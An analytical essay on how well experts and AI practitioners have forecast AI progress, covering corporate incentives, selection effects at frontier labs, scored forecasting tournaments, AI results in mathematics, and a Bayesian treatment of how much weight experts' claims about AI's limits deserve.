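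These accounts should be discounted somewhat, because people who left unhappily may be keener to talk, and after ChatGPT any neglected language model looks like a missed opportunity. Amazon told Goldman that the details about its model were out of date, and denied that Alexa had become a low priority. Goldman also reports that Amazon's early language models were much smaller than GPT-3 and nowhere near ready for a product, so better chips and more supportive managers might not have been enough.

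These accounts document the obstacles to building general models at Alexa reasonably well, but none gives the managers' forecasts for the arrival of general AI. A manager could have expected general models within five years and still have refused to spend the current quarter's budget on them.

### Rebuilding the assistants

In February 2025, Amazon launched Alexa+, which it described as "rebuilt from the ground up" around several large language models. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, says that "pattern matching and intent classification" had limited the old system. Developers can now connect a service and leave the wording of requests to the language models. Alexa+ still groups services and instructions into units Amazon calls "experts". It became free for Prime members in the United States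 in February 2026.

Apple first tried to keep the old Siri. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, told staff in August 2025 that the company had tried to merge the existing command system with one based on language models, but the hybrid did not work, according to MacRumors' *Why Apple's iOS 26.4 Siri Upgrade Will Be Bigger Than Originally Promised* (2026). Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri, gave a milder account in 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, saying that an upgrade built on top of the original Siri had worked but wasn't good enough, so Apple "tore it to the ground".

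In January 2026, Google and Apple jointly announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models (Google, 2026). Apple introduced its new assistant, Siri AI, that June (Apple, 2026). It also began retiring SiriKit, the older toolkit for connecting apps to Siri (Tech Times, *WWDC 2026*, 2026).

Both companies had spent about a decade building up domains, and both eventually replaced the core of the product. Their experience with the old method evidently gave them little head start. But the replacement also took them more than two years after ChatGPT, partly because a model that talks well may not reliably switch on the right lamp. Former Alexa staff told Goldman in 2024 that even the best models were too inconsistent at operating other software. A member of Alexa's original launch team argued in CMSWire that Alexa+ had still not solved basic problems of spoken conversation,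 such as knowing whose turn it is to talk.

### The reasons practitioners gave

Ng openly gave a reason for playing down distant AI. According to Lynch's paraphrase of his 2017 talk at Stanford, he argued that hype about evil AI was whitewashing a much more serious issue, the loss of jobs, and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to it. The idea that this motive made his predicted dates any later is conjecture, and he also had technical arguments for those dates. The motive is not evidence of when AGI would arrive either, because job losses in 2017 would have mattered just as much if AGI had been 20 years away.

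Some people without products to sell make the same argument about bias. In *Startups and academics clash*, Barfield (2025) reports that Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, is far more concerned about discrimination by existing AI than about superhuman machines. Kersting is an academic speaking in 2025, so his view is little evidence of what product builders thought in 2017.

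Pesenti wanted to get away from the hype. In January 2020 he told Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, "I don't believe in AGI." He called it a bad term, partly because he did not think human intelligence was a single general-purpose system and partly because the term was associated with ideas like the Singularity. He preferred goals such as software that could transfer skills between tasks or learn from less data. Four months later, OpenAI described GPT-3, which was a big step towards both. Pesenti's dislike of the term "AGI" is therefore a poor guide to which abilities he expected.

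Memories of earlier funding collapses may also have made people cautious. Funders cut back sharply on AI in the 1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, after researchers had promised too much. Brooks has worked in the field long enough to remember the second collapse, and he compares today's enthusiasm with earlier cycles. But neither Ng, in Lynch's article, nor Pesenti, in Kahn's, mentions these collapses, so this explanation of their views is conjecture.

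These motives should affect public remarks more than private beliefs. But researchers also gave late dates in surveys, where they had no audience to reassure, and most of the eminent people Martin Ford interviewed would give a date only anonymously. So a wish to sound sober in public probably explains only a small part of the late forecasts.

### Who gains from which date

Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, told Kahn that he judged the company's AI research lab by its effect on products, but gave it more time than a product team. Yann LeCun had set up the lab in 2013 with the explicit goal of achieving human-like intelligence. Its researchers could work towards that goal, but the company had most reason to value work such as improving hate speech detection.

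A company that sells today's AI does well if customers believe it will transform their business soon, and less well if they wait for something better or if regulators start to worry about superintelligence. Ng's view that adoption would be rapid and AGI was very distant would suit such a company well. There is no evidence that he chose this view for that reason, and an honest person could have reached it by looking at the products of 2016.

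Frontier labs have the opposite incentive. Barfield notes that early dates for AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. In early 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Amodei had said that AGI could come as early as 2026. Kersting attributed such forecasts to companies having "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Early dates probably help with hiring too, since ambitious researchers would rather join a project that might succeed within a few years. The incentive is real, but Kersting's claim that it influenced forecasts is an opinion.

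People who work for a company with such an incentive can still disagree with it. By mid-2024 Mark Zuckerberg had said that creating AGI was Meta's mission. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was still saying in 2025 that simply scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI.

Companies' official goals have changed quickly, though. Zuckerberg's announcement came about four years after Pesenti, as his head of AI, called AGI a bad term. In 2023 Amazon promoted Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, to lead a new effort to develop AGI, just before the company demonstrated a version of Alexa that wasn't ready to ship. ChatGPT gave companies new evidence about the technology and new commercial reasons to care about it at the same time, so we can't tell from the timing which did more to change their goals.

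### People who already believed it

Employees of frontier labs might expect AGI earlier than other people do even if working there didn't change their views. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are probably more likely to join the companies investing heavily in them.

As a made-up example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect general AI soon, and that 30% of them join frontier labs, compared with 5% of the other 800. Then 60% of the researchers who join frontier labs would expect general AI soon, compared with about 16% of those who don't join.

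| | Expect general AI soon | Do not | Share who expect it soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| At frontier labs | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Everywhere else | 140 | 760 | 16% |

Lab staff are now almost four times as likely to expect general AI soon, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey taken afterwards could not distinguish this from the effect of a workplace that changes its employees' minds.

Shane Legg's career fits this explanation, since he was already using the term AGI in 2001, about nine years before he helped to found DeepMind. But founders are an extreme case, and we can't infer much from them about the engineers who joined later for the salary or the computers. People also select themselves out of companies. Many of Goldman's sources left Amazon partly because they had lost hope that the new Alexa would ever be ready, and departures like theirs would leave a team with a larger share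 of people who were comfortable with the old approach.

Selection almost certainly happens, but its size is conjecture, and it explains optimism at the labs better than pessimism among product builders. The surveys found no clear gap between industry and academia, so there may not be much of a difference to explain outside the labs.

### What outsiders could read

OpenAI's staff saw the results of GPT-2 and GPT-3 before anyone else. They could also see trial runs and unpublished failures, and try the models themselves. This access must have been useful, but it can't explain the best-known practitioners' remarks. Neither model existed when Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, or when Grace and colleagues ran their first survey, so there were no such results to leak.

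From 2018 onwards, outsiders could read most of the argument for larger models within months:

| Date | What OpenAI made public |
|---|---|
| May 2018 | The analysis of how fast computing for the largest training runs was growing |
| February 2019 | GPT-2's results, with a small version of the model |
| November 2019 | The full GPT-2 model |
| January 2020 | The scaling laws for language models |
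| May 2020 | GPT-3's results |

Gwern Branwen worked outside the labs and came to the right conclusion from published papers, while some applied companies had relevant results of their own. Eric's team had been training language models inside Amazon since 2019. At Facebook, Pesenti named RoBERTa, a language model the company had pretrained on unlabelled text, as one of four inventions from the research lab that had made a big commercial difference. It had made automatic moderation possible in languages such as Burmese, which had too little digital text to train a separate system. Facebook could see by January 2020 that pretraining made up for missing data, but it was using the method to remove hateful posts.

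Private access probably gave lab staff a head start of some months and more confidence in what they had read. The size of this effect is conjecture, but a much larger effect would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 survey, whose respondents failed to foresee ChatGPT even though GPT-3 was already public.

### Forecasts before and after a change of job

These explanations make different predictions about people who move from a product company to a frontier lab, so the best way to separate the causes would be to ask such people for their forecasts before and after they move.

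| Explanation | What should happen to the forecast |
|---|---|
| The job changes beliefs | It moves earlier after the person arrives, even without new evidence |
| Selection | It was already earlier than former colleagues' forecasts before the move |
| Unpublished results | It moves soon after arrival, and former colleagues follow once the lab publishes |
| Pressure on public statements | The public date moves but the private one does not |

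Some existing records come close to this. Zhang's team compared 49 researchers' old and new forecasts, which is the right design, but very few of those researchers can have moved between product work and a frontier lab. Ng gave a distant date for evil AI while he was at Baidu and a similarly distant one for AGI in his 2019 course, after he had left. This is slight evidence against Baidu as the cause of his distant forecasts, though his later companies also taught or sold applied AI. Cotra moved her median forecast earlier without joining a lab.

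The LEAP panel could do better because it questions the same people repeatedly. If enough members change employers, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare their answers with those of members who stayed. That would come too late for the forecasts of 2015 to 2020, for which the most useful evidence would be dated private documents, such as job applications and emails in which people explained why they wanted to join OpenAI or why they turned it down. Asking them now would be less reliable, because years of success may lead people who joined in 2018 to remember being more confident than they were.

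## How experts' claims about AI's limits have fared since 2022

Almost none of the best-known remarks from 2015 to 2020 came with a probability. Experts' views of what AI can't do have since become easier to check, mainly because the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, has been asking experts for numerical forecasts of events with a deadline. The experts usually underestimated AI's test scores. In two trials of AI's usefulness to people at work, however, forecasters overestimated how much it would help.

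### Four AI questions from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. Four were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

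| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from school mathematics competitions | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters were both too pessimistic, the superforecasters much more so. On the Olympiad question, the experts had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, both far worse than answering 50%. But the four misses probably come mostly from one surprise about language models.

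The climate questions make the experts' lead over the superforecasters on AI look less impressive. Domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. Domain experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

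Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither group's members, taken individually, beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The institute notes that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

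### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Among other questions, they asked when a language model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by the time the study came out in July 2025.

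Ignorance of biology can't explain the error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. They knew how hard the questions were for a virologist, but to predict when models would reach the threshold, they also needed to know how well models already answered such questions and how fast the models were improving.

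Forecasters in the same field made the opposite mistake a few months later. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, then counted how many completed three basic laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

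| | Success with the internet only | Success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the trial found no sign that mid-2025 models helped. The median forecaster had expected the models to more than double the success rate.

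The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mostly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed without a language model. They predicted 30%, more than four times the true figure, and seem to have forgotten how hard their own work is for a beginner. They expected AI to add 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Parry and colleagues found that the ranking of the groups held up in most of their statistical checks.

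Programmers have also overestimated how much AI helps them, even when judging their own work. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The economists and machine learning researchers METR surveyed were even further off, predicting time savings of almost 40%.

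Sixteen people are a small sample, and developers who know their code intimately have the least to gain from a model without that knowledge. The result is also weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. But it shows that daily users can be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders their own work.

### What mathematicians said in 2024

Mathematics is the best-documented case, because leading mathematicians put their expectations on record about two years before the results came in.

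FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, when the best model could solve about 2% of its problems. According to AI World, the Fields medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers described the hardest problems as "exceptionally challenging", and Tao predicted that they would "resist AIs for several years". The mathematician Igor Pak thought some problems would take AI 5 or 10 years and others might take 50. Epoch AI later added a still harder fourth tier, on which the leading model at first scored 6.3%. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of that tier in September 2026, less than two years after FrontierMath appeared and sooner than Tao had predicted.

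Epoch AI also interviewed the Fields medallists Tao, Gowers and Richard Borcherds, and the Olympiad specialist Evan Chen, about when AI might automate mathematical research. All four thought it possible in principle. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", but was very uncertain. Tao thought AI was very unlikely to do research unassisted within three to four years, and expected people and machines to work together for a long time first. He said something like a Manhattan Project for automated mathematics might make unassisted research possible within a decade.

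The interviewees gave good reasons for caution, all of which were probably true of the models of 2024. Chen said that specialized areas had too little material to train on, and Tao estimated that some topics had perhaps a dozen relevant papers. Mathematicians also publish only their best proofs, so models aren't trained on the failed attempts that graduate students learn from. Tao said that systems at the time "just suck at" learning from an approach that hasn't worked.

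They also discussed ways around the shortage of data, including having models generate training data that a proof checker could verify. But Epoch AI noted that none of them mentioned reinforcement learning on a model's own chains of reasoning, the method behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. That method lets a model learn from its own failed attempts, the experience Tao said it lacked. Ng had made a similar mistake about supervised learning in 2015.

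Some of their predictions look right. Borcherds thought AI was "pretty close" to translating much of human mathematics into a form that a computer can check. Tao estimated that in about five years a mathematician would be able to explain a proof to an AI assistant and have it help write the formal version. His estimate was probably too cautious.

### The results of 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. Victoria Bazir, writing for the site Aigazine, gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%.

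People had solved only one of the seven in the 25 years since 2000. If solutions keep arriving at that rate, the chance of at least one more within *t* years is:

1 − e^(−*t*/25)

This comes to 18% over five years and 45% over fifteen. So the experts' figure for 2030 was about what someone would get by ignoring AI's progress and assuming that whoever solved the next problem would have used AI along the way. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute later suggested to one of its superforecasters that such a question must be harder than most, since there was so little history to go on. He said that it hadn't felt harder, but that what counted in the end was people's accuracy.

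OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. The 20% forecast for 2030 therefore has a Brier score of 0.64 and the 60% forecast for 2040 has a score of 0.16, where 0 is perfect. Experts in the top quarter scored below 0.04.

A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI published a much broader set of results, with full or partial solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. It counts at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal and estimates, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

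Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) records mathematicians' astonishment at an AI model's solutions. Tim Santens wrote of one result, "I thought [it] was complete science fiction." Roman Sauer found that the model had used a favourite trick of his in two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field.

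The model still fully solved only about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or 6% (63% of 372). A prediction that it would fail on a randomly chosen problem would have been right about 94% of the time. A mathematician can therefore be right that current models can't solve a particular problem and still be badly wrong about what they can do across the whole subject.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed within a day that the proof was correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, several independent programs checked the proof,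 and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis.

Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao had recently suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Their forecast covered only a short period, so it was less dismissive than it looks in hindsight. If that period was three months, the same rate would imply a 34% chance within a year (1 − 0.9⁴), far above what the history of these problems would suggest. The forecast still gets a poor Brier score of 0.81.

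The problem may also have been closer to a solution than mathematicians believed. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, forecasts like Tao's were wrong partly about the state of number theory, not just about AI.

Tao had said in March that people prized the hypothesis partly because a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains either.

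In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. The count also bears on a more modest claim about AI's limits, that it is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

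Even so, some doubts about AI mathematicians haven't been proved wrong. Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI system operating independently would settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer from 17 forecasters was December 2035, with about a one-in-four chance before 2030. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof doesn't meet the independence condition. Tao's forecast about unassisted research also extends another year or two.

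### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Not everyone underestimated AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts for five tests, most of them related to AI research. The last column of the table shows the improvement that the median respondent expected divided by the improvement that occurred.

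| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Expected share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
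| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

Four of the five forecasts were fairly good, and only Cybench was badly off. But the FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

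The respondents were an unusual group. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Those who put HLMI after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, even though a year of rapid progress should have favored people who expected it. The difference could easily be chance.

They were less accurate about the world outside the tests. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real share. Many respondents gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

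The LEAP panel did much worse with a coding test at the end of the same year. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. The jump was therefore smaller than it sounds, but the median expert had still expected it to take five years.

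### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research, published a survey of 475 people in March 2025. Of those asked, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. News reports such as The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* contrasted this figure with the much bolder forecasts of AI companies' leaders.

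Nobody can score this answer yet. It has no deadline, no probability and no agreed definition of AGI. "Current approaches" is also ambiguous, because by March 2025 it could have included training models to reason. If AGI arrives in 2029 from a much larger model with a better memory, both sides will say they were right. The answer also doesn't imply a late date, because a researcher who gave it could expect somebody to invent the missing method the next year.

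AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't refute the view of the 76% either. Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, in which case models could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A system that most people accept as AGI would count against the 76% if its developers built it mainly by scaling up the methods of 2025. Their view would gain support if the labs grew until the economy could no longer sustain the pace and still had no such system.

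Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put it at 1% and the domain experts at 9%. One philosopher's opinion is an odd standard for AGI, but it makes the forecasts possible to score by a set date.

### What the misses have in common

When experts predict that AI will pass a threshold in the 2030s, the only error that can show up before then is that they were too pessimistic. The biosecurity experts placed most of the thresholds they considered between 2030 and 2040, and models have already passed one of those and probably a second. If any of their forecasts were too optimistic, that won't be clear for years. The LEAP forecast for the coding test has the same problem. These misses are real, but they don't show how often experts are too pessimistic.

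Forecasts for a year or less are fairer evidence because by now they could have proved either too high or too low. They look more accurate overall, mainly because of the AI Digest survey. But the LEAP experts' coding forecast for 2026 proved too low within weeks, and the superforecasters gave long odds against a second Millennium problem being solved only months before the Riemann proof. Short horizons seem to help most when forecasters can extend a recent trend in test results.

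The kind of outcome made a clearer difference. Forecasters mostly expected too little of AI on tests, but too much in both trials. A test measures what a model can do alone on a tidy problem with a definite answer, while a trial's result also depends on how people use the model, and forecasters can be wrong about the people, as the virologists were. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because it also depends on real-world use, yet it grew far faster than enthusiasts expected. People may pay for AI that doesn't save them time, as METR's developers might well have done, or the two trials may have tested tasks for which the models were unusually unhelpful.

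Tests in pure mathematics resemble the actual work more closely than tests in most fields do. A computer can check a finished proof, and a correct proof is useful to other mathematicians without any customer, patient or manager having to change what they do. That may be why experts' most dramatic errors of 2026 about AI's limits concerned mathematics. A jump in test scores may not change a biologist's or a lawyer's work as quickly.

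It is harder to tell whether experts did better if they had used the latest models, since these studies mostly compare people by profession or track record. The best hint comes from the AI Digest survey, where news of o3 moved forecasts for FrontierMath from much too low to slightly too high. Knowing the current best result therefore mattered a great deal, at least on a test where scores had just jumped. METR's developers had plenty of hands-on experience, which is different from knowing the results. Tao also described the weaknesses of the 2024 models well, but those weaknesses were a poor guide to how long the FrontierMath problems would remain difficult for AI. Borcherds relied on an older memory of strong chess players telling him, 20 or 30 years earlier, that computers would never understand certain things about the game and would soon stop improving.

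## How much weight a claim about limits deserves

Someone can know exactly where a system fails and have little idea how long it will go on failing. The chess players in Borcherds's story probably knew better than almost anyone what the computers of their day played badly, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made a much better forecast without needing to know much chess. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, they plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues note this success in *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, but they also say that most past forecasts of AI have done poorly, so one success on a well-measured game doesn't prove much.

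### "AI can't write my patient notes"

A hospital doctor who says that AI can't do something is making a claim about what fails today, and usually also about why it fails and how long it will keep failing. Each part depends on a different kind of knowledge.

Doctors are very good at noticing what fails today. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the classic research on when to trust an expert's intuition. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that the subject has to be regular enough to learn, and that the expert needs long practice with feedback. A doctor who compares AI-written notes with the appointments they describe meets both conditions. Goldfarb's company, Forum AI, builds AI tests from experts' judgements, so it has a reason to rate those judgements highly, but it did not do the original research.

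Even this testimony covers only what the doctor could observe about the system they used, on the date they used it. The programmers in METR's study could see the code that AI wrote for them, but they couldn't see that using AI was slowing them down.

Explaining the failure usually takes both a domain expert and a technical expert. The Mozilla Foundation's *In 2025 AI adoption will continue to lag innovation* says that the two usually have to work together to solve problems such as the invented content that has appeared in AI note-taking. A doctor can see that a note mentions a drug the patient never took, but an engineer may have to find out whether the cause was a poor recording, missing access to the patient's records, or a weakness in the model.

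The reason for a failure matters because it determines what would end it. Privacy rules and a shortage of trained staff also delay AI in hospitals, and a better model would remove neither. Other failures disappear easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models suddenly got much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. Those models had added badly before, but not because they lacked the ability.

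A medical career helps least in judging how long a limit on AI will last. Nobody gets much practice at ten-year forecasts, because the feedback takes ten years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that AGI forecasting as a whole lacks resolved forecasts against which to check people's judgement. The useful evidence is how fast the error rate has been falling, what developers are working on, and who is paying for it, and people outside medicine can learn these things as well as doctors can.

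A more useful version of the doctor's claim might be: "In December 2026, our system invents a detail in one note out of 20, mostly because it can't see earlier records. I think there's a 70% chance it will still do so in more than one note out of 200 at the end of 2028." (The numbers are made up.) Colleagues could check the error rate this week, the hospital's engineers could test whether missing records cause most of the errors, and the forecast could be scored in two years.

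Writing the claim down also makes it harder to move the limit later. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago he and other computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI agents were breaking out of containment and solving Millennium Prize Problems. He thinks that time has come, and complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say nobody ever doubted AI could achieve the latest feat, then name another that would really change their minds. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans. One example is an AI system that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks.

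### Ten experts who say no

Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how far an expert's "no" should move someone's opinion. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance that a capability will arrive within five years. Experts say "no" in 90% of the cases where such a capability doesn't arrive and in 60% of the cases where it does. The rule is:

New odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.9)

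A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. An expert's "no" multiplies those odds by two-thirds, which gives 2 to 7, or about 22%. The opinion counts only a little because these experts often say "no" to things that later happen.

If ten experts say "no" independently, the odds shrink by two-thirds ten times and the chance falls below 1%. But experts who trained on the same methods and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between their answers, *n* experts are worth roughly this many independent ones:

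Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent experts. This figure comes from a formula for averaging equally correlated measurements, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no answers.

| Who says "no" | Independent opinions | Chance of arrival within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 30% |
| One expert | 1 | 22% |
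| Ten experts, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| A thousand experts, correlation 0.5 | 2.0 | 16% |
| Ten experts, correlation 0.1 | 5.3 | 5% |
| Ten independent experts | 10 | 0.7% |

Asking hundreds more experts who share the same assumptions barely changes the answer. It would be better to ask one expert who learned the subject differently.

Nobody has measured the correlation for claims about AI's limits, and 0.5 could be too high for some groups. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organization and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. But most AI researchers failed to anticipate general language models, which suggests a high correlation on at least that question.

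The 90% and 60% matter just as much. If experts said "no" 90% of the time whether or not the capability was coming, their answer would leave the chance at 30%. A "yes" from the experts in the example would be much stronger evidence than a "no". Experts say "yes" in 40% of the cases where the capability arrives and only 10% of the cases where it doesn't, so one "yes" would raise the chance from 30% to 63%. By the same logic, a radiologist who says AI will soon read scans unaided deserves more attention than one who says it won't, if radiologists seldom say it will without good reason.

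### Specialists, plans and trend lines

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events. The experts averaged 12 years in their fields, and most had doctorates. They typically assigned probabilities to three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or increasing its strength. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they barely beat a rule that gave each outcome an equal chance, and lost to simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. They were no more accurate within their own specialities than outside them. But they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that people who cite the study against experts tend to omit.

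Tetlock thought a little knowledge helped people make predictions, but that additional knowledge soon helped much less. Menand, in *Everybody’s an Expert*, quotes his view that leading specialists read new situations no better than "journalists or attentive readers of the New York Times". Experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that when political experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

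Tetlock's result about fame probably applies to AI, since the remarks people still quote from 2016 come mostly from people journalists liked to interview. His result about specialities probably applies too. The doctor is in an even weaker position than Tetlock's experts, who were at least forecasting events in fields they studied, because the future of medical AI depends largely on computing and machine learning.

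The success of simple rules is harder to carry over to AI. In politics, extending the recent past often means predicting that not much will change. In AI, it matters whether a forecaster assumes that performance will stay at its current level or keep improving at its current rate. Someone who assumed in 2022 that test scores would stay where they were would have done terribly.

Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds after a surprise. Those who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, moved about 59% as far as Bayes' theorem required. Those who explained everything with one big idea, the hedgehogs, moved 19% as far. If a result like GPT-3's should have raised someone's forecast from 30% to 60%, a typical fox would have gone to about 48% and a typical hedgehog to 36%. An expert's record of changing their mind may therefore be a better guide than their title to how much weight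 their claim deserves.

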